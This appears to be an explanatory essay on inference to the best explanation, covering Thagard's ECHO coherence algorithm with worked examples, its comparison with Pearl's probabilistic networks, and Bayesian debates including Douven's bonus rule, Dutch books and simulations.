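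Thagard regards the lack of a formula as a point in favour of his view. Defenders of the hypothetico-deductive method often assume that a single measure, such as degree of confirmation, is enough to evaluate a theory, but he thinks real scientific debates have several dimensions that no such measure captures. This is a reasonable defence of the criteria as a description of science, though less satisfying as advice to someone who has to decide. A more basic obstacle to weighting the criteria is that weights need quantities to multiply, and Thagard has left very few by arguing that variety has no formal measure and that auxiliary hypotheses cannot be counted.

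Ranking the theories on each criterion and then combining the rankings avoids the need for quantities, but it can fail when there are three theories. Suppose the order is X, Y, Z by consilience; Y, Z, X by simplicity; and Z, X, Y by analogy. Two of the three criteria then favour X over Y, two favour Y over Z, and two favour Z over X, so a majority vote produces no winner. The philosopher Samir Okasha has argued that the problem is general. As *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains, he applies a theorem about voting, proved by the economist Kenneth Arrow, to argue that no method of combining the rankings by separate virtues into one overall ranking can satisfy a short list of desirable conditions.

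The theorem does not apply to Thagard's own examples, because it needs at least three options and each example compares only two theories. It also does not rule out methods that use more than rankings, such as how much better one theory does than another on each criterion. Such methods require numerical scores on the criteria, which Thagard did not attempt to give in 1978. Thagard (1989) later presented an algorithm that combines breadth, simplicity and analogy in a single calculation.

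## Explanatory coherence: the criteria turned into an algorithm

In *Explanatory coherence*, Thagard (1989) judged theories by which pairs of propositions "cohere" (fit together) and which "incohere" (resist fitting together), rather than giving theories separate scores for breadth, simplicity and analogy. His computer program, ECHO, uses all the pairs to work out which propositions to accept. A hypothesis deserves acceptance if it coheres better overall than its competitors.

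### The seven principles

Thagard revised his principles over the years. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a later version, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Symmetry.** If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P. The same holds for incoherence.
2. **Explanation.** If P₁, …, Pₘ together explain Q, then (a) each of them coheres with Q, (b) they cohere with one another, and (c) the degree of coherence in both cases is inversely proportional to m, the number of propositions doing the explaining.
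3. **Analogy.** If P₁ explains Q₁, P₂ explains Q₂, P₁ is analogous to P₂ and Q₁ is analogous to Q₂, then P₁ coheres with P₂ and Q₁ with Q₂.
4. **Data priority.** Propositions that describe the results of observation have some acceptability on their own.
5. **Contradiction.** Propositions that contradict each other incohere.
6. **Competition.** If P and Q both explain R, they incohere unless they are explanatorily connected. They are connected if one helps to explain the other, or if they help to explain something together.
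7. **Acceptability.** (a) How acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with the other propositions in the system. (b) If many relevant observations remain unexplained, a hypothesis that explains only a few of them becomes less acceptable.

Principle 2(a) accounts for breadth, because a hypothesis gains one coherence relation for each piece of evidence it explains. Thagard assigns simplicity to 2(b) and 2(c) together, and gives analogy its own principle. As in his 1978 account, a resemblance between two hypotheses counts only if they also explain similar things.

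The 1989 principles did not include competition and made propositions incoherent only if they contradicted each other. Thagard had tried to stretch "contradiction" to cover rivals that could both be true. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have helped to kill off the dinosaurs, but scientists treat them as conflicting explanations. The competition principle covers such cases directly. It also gives a rough answer to Harman's question about which hypotheses compete. Two hypotheses compete if they explain the same fact, unless there is reason to think otherwise, as when a patient may well have two diseases.

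The second principle works only if explaining a claim requires more than implying it. Otherwise Newton's mechanics would cohere with the claim that the moon is hollow. Thagard avoids this result by applying the principle only to explanations that scientists have proposed.

Thagard needs the same restriction to defend 2(c). In 1978 he had refused to count auxiliary hypotheses, since anyone can turn two into one by writing "and" between them. Principle 2(c) does count them, so it relies on scientists dividing their assumptions in some natural way. He had also valued the variety of the facts explained more than their number. In the algorithm, each piece of evidence is one proposition, and the principles allow someone to enter the two black legs of the priest's trousers as separate facts.

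### How ECHO works

ECHO is a connectionist program, meaning it is built from simple linked units, like a neural network. Each unit stands for a whole proposition. Unlike the networks inside AI models, ECHO doesn't learn, and fixed rules determine the strength of every link.

The user types in statements such as "H1 and H2 together explain E1", marks some propositions as data, and lists contradictions and analogies. The program then does the following:

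1. It creates one unit for each proposition, with a starting activation of 0, and a special evidence unit whose activation is always 1.
2. It puts an excitatory link, with a positive weight, between any two propositions that cohere. It also links the special evidence unit to every proposition marked as data.
3. It puts an inhibitory link, with a negative weight, between any two propositions that incohere.
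4. It updates all the activations at once, again and again, until they stop changing.
5. It reads a final activation above 0 as acceptance and one below 0 as rejection. The limits are 1 and −1.

To update unit j, the program first adds up the signals that reach it. If wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between units i and j, and aᵢ(t) is the activation of unit i at cycle t, the net input is

netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ(t)

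The new activation is then

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(1 − aⱼ(t)), if netⱼ > 0

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − θ) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) + 1), otherwise

Here θ is a decay rate, which pulls every activation towards 0 on each cycle. The last factor on each line shrinks as a unit nears its limit, so no activation can go past 1 or −1. Thagard's default values are 0.04 for excitatory links, −0.06 for inhibitory links and 0.05 for decay.

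### A small network

Suppose H1 explains two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, while H2 explains only E1. The two hypotheses compete because both explain E1. Five excitatory links, each with a weight of 0.04, connect the special evidence unit to E1 and E2, H1 to E1 and E2, and H2 to E1. One inhibitory link, with a weight of −0.06, connects H1 and H2.

On the first cycle, only the evidence receives any input. E1 and E2 each have a net input of 0.04 × 1, so each rises to 0.04. On the second cycle, the hypotheses receive input from the evidence, with H1 receiving 0.04 × (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.0032 and H2 receiving 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. From the third cycle on, the two hypotheses also inhibit each other.

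| Cycle | E1 | E2 | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
| 20 | 0.417 | 0.408 | 0.224 | 0.057 |
| 50 | 0.524 | 0.522 | 0.429 | −0.021 |
| Settled | 0.518 | 0.548 | 0.513 | −0.167 |

H2 rises for about twenty cycles because it explains E1. By then H1 is strong enough that its inhibition of H2 outweighs the support from E1, and H2 falls, dropping below 0 at about cycle 45. The values settle after about 200 cycles.

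The settled values can be checked by hand, because when a unit stops changing, the equation reduces to a = net / (|net| + 0.05). H1's net input is 0.04 × (0.518 + 0.548) − 0.06 × (−0.167), or about 0.0527, which gives 0.0527 / 0.1027 = 0.51. H2's negative activation makes the second term positive, so the rejection of H2 slightly raises H1's activation. H2's net input is 0.04 × 0.518 − 0.06 × 0.513, or about −0.010, which gives −0.010 / 0.060 = −0.17.

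Two hypotheses explain E1, but its final activation is slightly lower than E2's because its link to the rejected H2 pulls it down. In larger networks, this effect can be strong enough to cause a piece of evidence to be rejected. Thagard intended this, since observers sometimes make mistakes.

### Splitting a hypothesis in two

Suppose that H1 consists of two assumptions, H1a and H1b, and that neither explains anything without the other. In *Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence*, Eliasmith and Thagard (1997) halve the excitatory weights, from 0.04 to 0.02, when an explanation requires two hypotheses. H1a and H1b then each have a link of 0.02 to E1 and another to E2, and they also have an excitatory link to each other. H2, which explains E1 by itself, keeps its link of 0.04.

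E1 and E2 now give each half of H1 only half the support they gave the whole. If the link between the halves also has a weight of 0.02, and H2 conflicts only with H1a, the network settles at about 0.38 for H1a, 0.36 for H1b and −0.04 for H2. The broader theory still wins, but by much less than before, as the simplicity criterion would suggest.

This result also depends on the inhibitory links. Both halves help to explain E1, so under the competition principle H2 competes with each of them. If each half inhibits H2 at the full −0.06, H2 receives twice the inhibition and falls to about −0.49, while the halves rise to about 0.55. That is higher than the undivided H1 reached, so splitting the theory has helped it. Eliasmith and Thagard mention a reduction only for excitatory links. A program that follows the competition principle has to weaken the inhibitory links of co-hypotheses too, because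 otherwise it can reward complexity instead of penalizing it.

Schoch (2000), in *A fuzzy measure for explanatory coherence*, argues that pairwise links don't adequately represent explanations that involve more than two propositions. If other evidence refuted H1b, for example, H1a would no longer explain E1, but its link of 0.02 to E1 would remain. Schoch's alternative measures the explanation as a unit. Coherence goes up to the extent that the explaining propositions and the explained one are true together, and down to the extent that the explaining propositions are true and the explained one is false.

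### The cases and the sensitivity tests

By 1989 Thagard had run ECHO on more than a dozen scientific and legal arguments, including Lavoisier's case against phlogiston, Darwin's case against creation, and the debates about continental drift and the extinction of the dinosaurs. Later runs covered Copernicus against Ptolemy and Newton against Descartes. Ranney and Thagard (1988), in *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics*, used ECHO to model how people learning elementary physics changed their minds.

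Eliasmith and Thagard's run on the theories of light is the easiest to examine, because they print the whole input. It has 31 propositions: two wave hypotheses, five particle hypotheses, 23 observations, and one false prediction that they attribute to the particle theory. They took the observations from an 1833 table in which the physicist Baden Powell compared the two theories phenomenon by phenomenon. In the input, the wave theory explains 21 of the observations, 20 of them using only the hypothesis that light is a wave. The particle theory explains 11, and for four of those it needs an extra hypothesis, such as Newton's fits. The wave hypothesis settles at 0.94 and the particle hypothesis at −0.85. The particle theory's four extra hypotheses all end below −0.5.

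To test how far such results depend on the three default values, Thagard made 1,000 runs for most of the major examples, trying values between 0.01 and 0.1 for excitation, inhibition and decay. ECHO performed well as long as excitation was low relative to inhibition. With too much excitation, activations could circulate without settling, or contradictory propositions could both be accepted.

The small network shows the second danger. With inhibition at −0.04, the same strength as excitation, H1 settles at about 0.45 and H2 at about 0.08, so both count as accepted. With inhibition at −0.10, H1 settles at about 0.64 and H2 at −0.47. H1 ends higher each time, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the inhibition value, which Thagard chose because it tends to make networks settle quickly.

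Mills and Gutierrez (2016), in *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*, similarly complain that ECHO's other adjustable settings are arbitrary, including the impact of simplicity, the impact of analogy and the level of scepticism. Thagard replies that he uses the same default values for every example, so he can't adjust the program to get the historically correct answer in a particular case. This is a good reply to the charge of tuning, but it isn't a reason to think these defaults are the right ones for weighing breadth against simplicity.

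Thagard also found that larger networks needed no more cycles to settle than small ones. His 15 main applications took under two minutes in total on a workstation of the time. He had no proof that ECHO would always settle.

### The comparison with Pearl's networks

Around the time ECHO appeared, the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a different way of reasoning with networks. In a Pearl network, each node is a variable, such as a patient's temperature, and each link is an arrow from a cause to its effect. His method computes a probability for each value of each variable. Thagard compared the two methods in detail, partly to find out whether ECHO was just a rough version of Pearl's.

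ECHO's links run both ways, whereas the arrows in Pearl's networks run only one way and cannot form a cycle. Pearl's basic method also fails if two nodes are connected by more than one path. ECHO networks contain many such pairs, because rival theories usually explain many of the same facts. The standard remedy was to merge nodes into clusters, so that two hypotheses become one node with four values (both true, only the first, only the second, neither).

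Pearl's method also needs many more numbers. Suppose four hypotheses together explain Q. ECHO needs only that statement. A Pearl network needs the probability of Q, and of not-Q, for each of the sixteen combinations of true and false among the four hypotheses, which makes 32 numbers. Thagard sketched a program that would turn ECHO's input into a Pearl network and worked out what it would require for the largest ECHO simulation, Copernicus against Ptolemy:

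- The simulation has 143 propositions. Listing a probability for every combination of them would take 2¹⁴³ numbers, which is more than 10⁴³.
- A Pearl network would reduce this to 45,348 conditional probabilities. ECHO's weights could supply only 469 of them.
- The 80 explaining hypotheses all connect with one another through chains of cooperation or competition. Clustering them would produce a single node with 2⁸⁰ values.

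Eliasmith and Thagard say the theories of light would require 184 conditional probabilities. That is manageable, but someone would still have to estimate, for instance, how probable the colours of thin plates are if the theory of fits is false.

Thagard then tried ECHO on one of Pearl's own examples. Mr Holmes is at work when his neighbour, a practical joker, calls to say that Holmes's burglar alarm has gone off. The radio reports an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm. The earthquake explains both the alarm and the report, while a burglary explains only the alarm, so the two hypotheses compete much as H1 and H2 did. ECHO accepts the earthquake and rejects the burglary.

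If Holmes knows that burglaries nearly always trigger the alarm and earthquakes seldom do, the user can give the two explanations strengths such as 0.8 and 0.1. Thagard accounts for how common burglaries are in the neighbourhood by adding the burglary rate as another hypothesis, which explains both the crime statistics and, weakly, this burglary. This works, but it is roundabout, since Pearl's method uses the rate directly. Thagard agrees that when there are few variables and the probabilities are known, one should use the probabilities.

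He concludes that probability is "the epistemology of Eternal Beings" and explanatory coherence is for everyone else. He expects coherence to be most useful for social and scientific reasoning and least useful for games of chance, with law and medicine in between.

The practical part of this argument is persuasive for the methods Thagard considered, though he allows that there might be more efficient ones. Pearl had simplified models that need far fewer numbers, but Thagard set these aside because they assume, for example, that an event is false if all its listed causes are false. The missing information still matters in ECHO, however. A Pearl network requires a probability for each explanation, whereas ECHO gives every explanation the same strength unless the user enters another. This is also an assumption about how strongly causes produce their effects, and it will sometimes be a bad one.

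### Who decides what explains what

In replies published alongside the 1989 article, several researchers objected that ECHO leaves most of the judgments to its user. The program can't tell whether oxygen explains combustion, so the user has to enter that it does. The user also decides what counts as evidence and which things are analogous.

Thagard replies that his theory takes explanatory relations as given and is compatible with various accounts of what explanation is. This is a reasonable division of labour, and it follows Lipton's view that people can recognise explanations without having a theory of them. But it limits what a successful run can establish. The runs on oxygen and evolution model the arguments of Lavoisier and Darwin, who naturally listed the facts that suited them. Adding Kuhn's example of the similarity between metals to the input would give the phlogiston theory one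 more link.

The theories of light show how much the encoding can matter even when the source is fairly careful. Powell supported the wave theory, though he meant his table to be impartial. He graded both theories' explanations of absorption as imperfect. For reflection at the boundary of a transparent medium, he graded the particle theory's explanation as imperfect and the wave theory's as perfect. The ECHO input treats all four as full-strength explanations. This simplification favours the particle theory, which still loses, so it doesn't undermine the result, but such choices could decide a closer contest.

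Hobbs, another commentator, asked whether the network was needed. He proposed counting the pieces of evidence a theory explains and subtracting the number of hypotheses it uses, claiming that this gives the same verdicts as ECHO. It does for the theories of light, where the wave theory scores 21 − 2 = 19 and the particle theory 11 − 5 = 6. Thagard answered that the two methods can disagree in many cases. For example, adding a deeper hypothesis that explains an existing one lowers the score by one on Hobbs's count but adds support in ECHO. Thagard is right that the methods differ, but a famous victory as one-sided as the wave theory's can't show which is better.

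Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, object that ECHO's principles, which the user can't change, stay the same whatever the evidence. On Kuhn's view, by contrast, a scientific revolution can change what counts as a good explanation. They suggest that Darwin made analogy respectable because his theory needed it. Thagard thinks such changes are much exaggerated and points out that earlier scientists had also argued by analogy. Huygens compared light with sound more than 150 years before the *Origin*, which supports Thagard on the use of analogy.

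### What an activation means

H1's final activation of 0.51 can't be a probability, since activations can be negative, as H2's is. Thagard shows how to convert activations into the right range by adding 1, dividing by 2, and then scaling the values of contradictory propositions so that they sum to 1. If H1 and H2 contradicted each other, this would turn their values into about 0.64 and 0.36. The results look like probabilities, but they depend on the default Thagard picked for inhibition.

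He replies that nobody has settled what probabilities mean either. Philosophers interpret them as frequencies, propensities or degrees of belief, or in terms of possible worlds, and all of these interpretations are open to challenge. That is true, but a forecaster who gives many events a probability of 0.9 can still check whether about nine in ten of them happen, and there is no similar check on an activation of 0.9. It seems better to rely only on the activation's sign, which fits Thagard's view that people accept or reject hypotheses and don't usually assign them exact degrees of belief.

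Mangan and Palmer also noticed that the theory is about the coherence of a whole system, but ECHO chooses between hypotheses by comparing the activations of single units. They proposed switching on each hypothesis in turn, letting the network settle around it, and then choosing the hypothesis that produces the most coherent network.

Eliasmith and Thagard use a later definition that states what the whole system should achieve. Each possible division puts every proposition in either an accepted set or a rejected set. An excitatory link is satisfied if both its propositions are in the same set, and an inhibitory link is satisfied if they are in different sets. W is the sum of the strengths of the satisfied links, ignoring minus signs. The most coherent division is the one with the highest W.

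In the small network, accepting E1, E2 and H1 and rejecting H2 satisfies every link except the one between H2 and E1, so W = 4 × 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.22. Accepting all four propositions satisfies the five excitatory links and gives 0.20. Accepting H2 in place of H1 gives 0.18. The first division has the highest W of any possible division, and ECHO reached it. If inhibition were only 0.04 strong, the first two divisions would tie at 0.20, which is another way to see why inhibition has to be stronger than excitation.

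This definition doesn't mention units or activations. McDermott (1989) makes the relevant distinction in his title, *Optimization and connectionism are two different things*. The problem is to find the best division, and a connectionist program is one way to search for it. The best division is very hard to compute for large systems, and programs like ECHO only approximate it. The definition gives the result a clearer meaning than an activation alone does, but W still depends on the chosen weights.

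### Whether coherence is enough

The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein argued that coherence can't explain why physicists came to accept the wave theory. Like John Stuart Mill, he thought a hypothesis needs "independent warrant", meaning some evidence besides its ability to explain the phenomena and its fit with other hypotheses. A set of propositions can be perfectly coherent and still include improbable ones.

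ECHO's equations give this worry some force. If we add to the small network a hypothesis H3 that explains only H1 and has no evidence of its own, H3 settles at about 0.32, so it counts as accepted, and H1 rises from 0.51 to 0.58. Thagard wants hypotheses to gain from being explained, and in a murder trial a motive does help the prosecution. But a motive helps because there is usually some evidence for it or because such motives are common, whereas H3's only support is that it would explain H1.

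Data priority prevents the worst result, a coherent fiction with no observations in it, because all activation starts from the evidence. But H3 still receives activation indirectly. The seventh principle's penalty for leaving many observations unexplained wouldn't remove H3 either, because that penalty concerns the evidence as a whole.

Eliasmith and Thagard reply that Achinstein misdescribes the history. He says the wave theorists first argued that light had to be either waves or particles and then ruled out particles. But they say he offers no text in which the wave theorists argued for the first step. In their view, physicists compared these two theories because no others had any record of explaining things, and it was enough that the wave theory explained more, with fewer assumptions and no false predictions. That justifies preferring the wave theory to the particle theory, but it is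 a weaker reason to think that light really is a wave in the ether, as most of the physicists went on to believe.

The two sides also disagree about what the physicists said. Eliasmith and Thagard quote Thomas Young praising principles that reduce many different phenomena to "coherent and universal laws". But in another passage they quote, Young uses the language of probability. He objects to the particle theory because it requires edges of very different shapes and materials to bend light with equal force, and he says there is "some improbability" in that.

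## Whether a better explanation is a more probable one

Young found the particle theory's assumption about edges both unsatisfying as an explanation and improbable. If good explanations are generally more probable than bad ones, people who look for the best explanation will tend to find the truth. But probability theory has a rule for revising beliefs in light of new evidence that doesn't involve explanation.

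### Bayes' rule

Suppose that of every 100 patients with a certain cough, 20 have pneumonia and 80 have bronchitis. Doctors hear crackling in the chests of 12 of the pneumonia patients and 8 of the bronchitis patients. A new patient with this cough has a 0.2 probability of pneumonia. If her chest crackles, the probability rises to 0.6, because 12 of the 20 patients whose chests crackle have pneumonia.

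Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, puts this calculation in general form. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the rival hypotheses. For the patient, the posterior is (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.6.

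Bayesians hold that people's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and change according to Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bayesianism as the dominant view of how evidence supports hypotheses. Many Bayesians place few limits on priors, the degrees of belief people hold before seeing the evidence, so two people can start with very different priors and both count as rational.

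### Loveliness and likeliness

Lipton distinguished two meanings of "best explanation." The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, while the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. These can be different explanations. "Somebody was in the kitchen last night" is almost certainly true but explains very little about the jam and the milk carton. Newton's mechanics, which Lipton considered one of the loveliest explanations in science, turned out to be false in its original form.

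If "best" meant "most probable", inference to the best explanation would be useless as advice, because people would know to accept the most probable hypothesis but not how to find it. Lipton therefore defended the claim that the explanation that would provide the deepest understanding, if true, is also the one most likely to be true. *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (Elliott, 2021) quotes this claim from Lipton's book.

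It isn't obvious why a better explanation should be more probable. Cabrera quotes Lipton as asking, "Why should we live in the loveliest of all possible worlds?" Lipton named this problem "Voltaire's objection", after Voltaire, who mocked the idea that ours is the best of all possible worlds.

One could try to use the history of science to test whether better explanations are more probable, but a fair count would have to include both the lovely theories that succeeded and those that failed, and Cabrera knows of no one who has made such a count. The philosopher Elliott Sober has pointed out that we remember the successes and forget the many failures. Whewell claimed that no theory supported by consilience had ever turned out to be false, but Newton's theory of gravity, which he praised for its consilience, later gave way to Einstein's.

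Taking the virtues one at a time seems more promising. Fit with background knowledge is easy to connect with probability, since we already have reason to think a hypothesis improbable if it fits badly with what we know. The case for simplicity in Thagard's sense is also fairly good. Suppose two theories are equally probable, and one needs all the auxiliary hypotheses of the other and some more. Cabrera argues that the theory with fewer assumptions, together with those assumptions, must be at least as probable as its rival together with its own. This follows only if the shared assumptions are equally probable under both theories, but that will often be roughly true. Usually the two sets only partly overlap, and then it matters how much independent support each has.

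Cabrera argues that other virtues, including precision, scope and a detailed mechanism, tend to make a hypothesis less probable because they make it claim more. Scope is close to consilience, the criterion Thagard relied on most, so this is a serious worry about that criterion.

### Using explanation to set the probabilities

Lipton thought Bayesians should welcome explanatory reasoning because Bayes' rule requires numbers that people seldom have. Nobody knows how likely a burglar in the kitchen would be to leave the crumbs, the jam and the empty carton. But most people can tell that the burglar is a contrived explanation, and they can use that judgement to give the hypothesis a low prior or the evidence a low likelihood. On this view, thinking about explanations helps people approximate the answer Bayes' rule would give.

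The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a difficulty about the advice to give good explanations higher priors. Someone might think explanation has nothing to do with evidence but happen to give the best explanations even higher priors than Lipton's follower does. It is unclear whether that person should raise those priors, lower them or leave them alone. A strict Bayesian might also say that nobody should use the rule when the probabilities can't be estimated.

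Jonathan Weisberg has proposed a firmer role for explanation. Some Bayesians recommend giving rival hypotheses equal priors when there is no reason to favour any of them, but the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The snack gets 1/2 if the only alternative is "something else", but 1/3 if the alternatives are a burglar and a hoax. Weisberg suggests that explanatory considerations can favour some divisions over others, though he admits that he has not worked out how.

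Lipton's view is a believable account of how people cope without statistics. But it doesn't answer Voltaire's objection, because judging an explanation to be contrived helps only if contrived explanations really are less probable.

The philosopher Leah Henderson defends a different way of reconciling inference to the best explanation with Bayesianism, which she calls emergent compatibilism. She argues that Bayesians don't have to add a preference for good explanations, because that preference already follows from priors and likelihoods they have other reasons to adopt.

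Two theories about a coin can illustrate the idea. One is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has some fixed probability of landing heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally probable. The second theory can accommodate any result by adjusting the value, much as critics said the phlogiston theory could accommodate any experiment. Under the fair-coin theory, the probability of five heads in ten tosses is 0.25. Under the adjustable theory it is only 0.09, because all eleven possible numbers of heads are equally probable. With equal priors, getting five heads raises the probability of the fair-coin theory to 0.73, while getting nine would lower it to 0.10.

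So Bayes' rule penalises the adjustable theory for its flexibility without any special rule in favour of simplicity, and the penalty disappears when the theory needs that flexibility to fit the evidence. This answers Voltaire's objection much better than an appeal to history does. But it works for only one kind of simplicity, and it depends on how the adjustable theory spreads its probability over the possible values. It also gives no reason to think familiar mechanisms are more probable.

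### Roche and Sober's objection

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that being explanatory is no evidence at all. Let O be an observation, H a hypothesis, and X the claim that H would explain O if both were true. According to Roche and Sober,

P(H | O and X) = P(H | O)

On this view, once we know how probable an observation makes a hypothesis, learning that the hypothesis would explain the observation does not change that probability. In the main example, statistics show that 90 per cent of people with a certain lung cancer have smoked, so the probability that a patient with this cancer has smoked is 0.9. It should stay at 0.9 even after we learn that smoking causes the cancer and doesn't merely accompany it.

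In *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, McCain and Poston (2024) repeat a reply they first published in 2014. They distinguish the balance of evidence, which is how probable it makes a claim, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Before rolling an ordinary-looking die, one should assign a probability of 5/6 to the claim that it won't land on 1. After a million rolls, about a sixth of them 1s, the probability is still 5/6, but much more evidence supports it. Similarly, discovering how smoking causes cancer may leave the probabilities unchanged but give more reason to believe in the connection. If part of the statistical data turned out to be fabricated, the causal explanation would keep the probability high.

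Critics respond that the million rolls do change the probability that the die is fair. McCain and Poston answer with a case that doesn't involve chances. If several excellent witnesses have already made a claim almost certain, a few more barely change its probability, but they still add evidence.

This reply is right that explanations can make a belief more robust, but it doesn't refute Roche and Sober's equation, which is about how probable H is now. Nevin Climenhaga disputes the equation itself. He argues that in cases like the smoking example, the observation supports the hypothesis only if some explanatory connection underlies the statistics. If smoking and cancer had gone together among past patients purely by chance, the 90 per cent figure would give no reason to expect the same of the next patient.

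Climenhaga's point seems more important to me because it concerns where the 0.9 comes from. Roche and Sober hold that number fixed, and once it is fixed, explanation may add nothing further. But in most cases where people need inference to the best explanation, nobody has fixed the number yet.

### A bonus for the best explanation

A more radical view is that explanation should change people's beliefs by more than Bayes' rule allows. Bas van Fraassen described a rule of this kind in 1989 in order to attack it. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, defends it. For hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, of which exactly one is true, the new probability is

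P_new(Hᵢ) = [P(Hᵢ) P(E | Hᵢ) + b(Hᵢ)] / Σⱼ [P(Hⱼ) P(E | Hⱼ) + b(Hⱼ)]

Here b(Hᵢ) is a fixed bonus c if Hᵢ is the best explanation of the evidence so far, and 0 otherwise. If two hypotheses tie, they share the bonus. With c = 0, this is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a coin's bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and each value has a prior of 1/3. The coin lands heads once. Following van Fraassen, Douven counts the bias closest to the observed proportion of heads as the best explanation. Here that bias is 0.7. The table shows the effect of a bonus of 0.1.

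| Bias | Prior × likelihood | Posterior by Bayes' rule | With bonus added | Posterior with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.233 | 0.47 | 0.333 | 0.56 |
| Total | 0.500 | 1 | 0.600 | 1 |

Bayes' rule already favours the bias of 0.7, because it made the head most probable. The bonus favours it again for the same reason.

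The bonus rule also makes the probabilities depend on the order of the evidence. If the next toss is a tail, the best explanation becomes a bias of 0.5, and the three probabilities become 0.22, 0.46 and 0.32. If the tail had come first and the head second, they would be 0.32, 0.46 and 0.22. Bayes' rule gives 0.31, 0.37 and 0.31 in either order. It is hard to see why the order should matter to someone who has observed one head and one tail.

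### The Dutch book argument

Van Fraassen's objection uses a betting argument from the philosopher David Lewis. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who takes them but together guarantee a loss. Lewis showed that a bookmaker who knows someone's rule for changing her beliefs can make a Dutch book against her if that rule differs from Bayes' rule.

The three coins are enough to build one. Before the toss, a woman who follows the bonus rule makes two bets with a bookmaker:

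- She sells him a ticket that pays £90 if the bias is 0.7. The ticket is void, and she refunds the price, if the coin lands tails. Given heads, she currently thinks the probability of that bias is 0.467, so £42 is a fair price.
- She bets £4 on heads at even odds, which is fair because her probability of heads is 0.5.

If the coin lands heads, her probability for a bias of 0.7 rises to 0.556. She now considers £50 a fair price for a ticket that pays £90 if the bias is 0.7, so she buys one from the bookmaker. Her two tickets cancel out whatever the bias is. She has paid £50, received £42 and won £4 on the toss, so she is down £4. If the coin lands tails, the first ticket is void and she loses her £4 bet, so she is down £4 either way.

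Someone who follows Bayes' rule would still value the ticket at £42 after seeing heads, so the bookmaker would have nothing to exploit. Van Fraassen concluded that a probabilistic version of inference to the best explanation is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule and irrational if it doesn't.

Douven has several replies. In 1999 he argued that one should judge a rule for changing beliefs together with the decision rules that go with it. A woman who looks ahead before betting could see the loss coming and decline the bets. He also compares the loss to the cost of eating in a restaurant. Diners know they will spend money they could save by cooking at home, but this is not an argument against restaurants if the meal is worth the price. The bonus rule might likewise have benefits that are worth the risk of meeting a clever bookmaker.

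The restaurant comparison is fair, as few people ever meet such a bookmaker. But it leaves Douven having to show what the benefit is.

### Douven's simulations

Douven answers that the bonus rule is faster than Bayes' rule at giving the truth a high probability. He simulated a coin with eleven possible biases, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, all with equal priors. For each bias he generated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses. After every toss, one agent updated by Bayes' rule and another by the bonus rule, with a bonus of 0.05. He recorded when each agent first gave the true bias a probability above 0.9, and when that probability went above 0.9 and stayed there for the rest of the sequence.

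The bonus rule was generally faster on both measures. For biases from 0.1 to 0.5, it most often reached the threshold around the 100th toss, while the most common time for Bayes' rule was much later for most of these biases. The difference was statistically significant for every bias Douven tested in this range except 0.1. For a coin that always lands heads, he reports that the bonus rule needed 14 tosses and Bayes' rule needed 23.

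The drawback of this speed is that the bonus often goes to a false hypothesis. If a fair coin is tossed ten times, the chance of exactly five heads is only about 0.25, so the chance that the bonus goes to the wrong bias after the tenth toss is about 0.75. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, the chance of a mistake is still about 0.17 after 100 tosses, but it is below 0.0001 after 1,000.

Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability someone gives each hypothesis and its truth value, 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. The scores after one head in the three-coin example are as follows.

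| True bias | Score under Bayes' rule | Score with bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

The bonus improves the score if the bias is 0.7 and worsens it otherwise. Weighting each row by its Bayesian posterior gives an expected score of 0.631 for Bayes' rule and 0.643 for the bonus rule, where lower is better. In general, anyone who judges by her current probabilities will expect Bayes' rule to give the most accurate new ones. Some Bayesians prefer this result to the Dutch book argument because it concerns accuracy rather than money.

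Douven objects that the result concerns only expected accuracy, and only after the next update. This expected accuracy is also calculated with the old probabilities, which the person is about to give up. In his simulations, the bonus rule had worse average Brier scores than Bayes' rule for most biases, but none of the differences was statistically significant. He rightly warns against treating this as a victory for the bonus rule. Each bias had the same number of runs, matching the equal priors, so Bayes' rule must have the better expected score when we average over all the biases. The lack of significance shows only that the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

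He concludes that the right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation, and that the bonus rule has an advantage because people can adjust the size of the bonus. In *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, Trpin and Pellert simulated agents who were only partly certain which side the coin had landed on. Their version of the bonus rule gave the actual bias a high probability more often than the corresponding Bayesian rule did.

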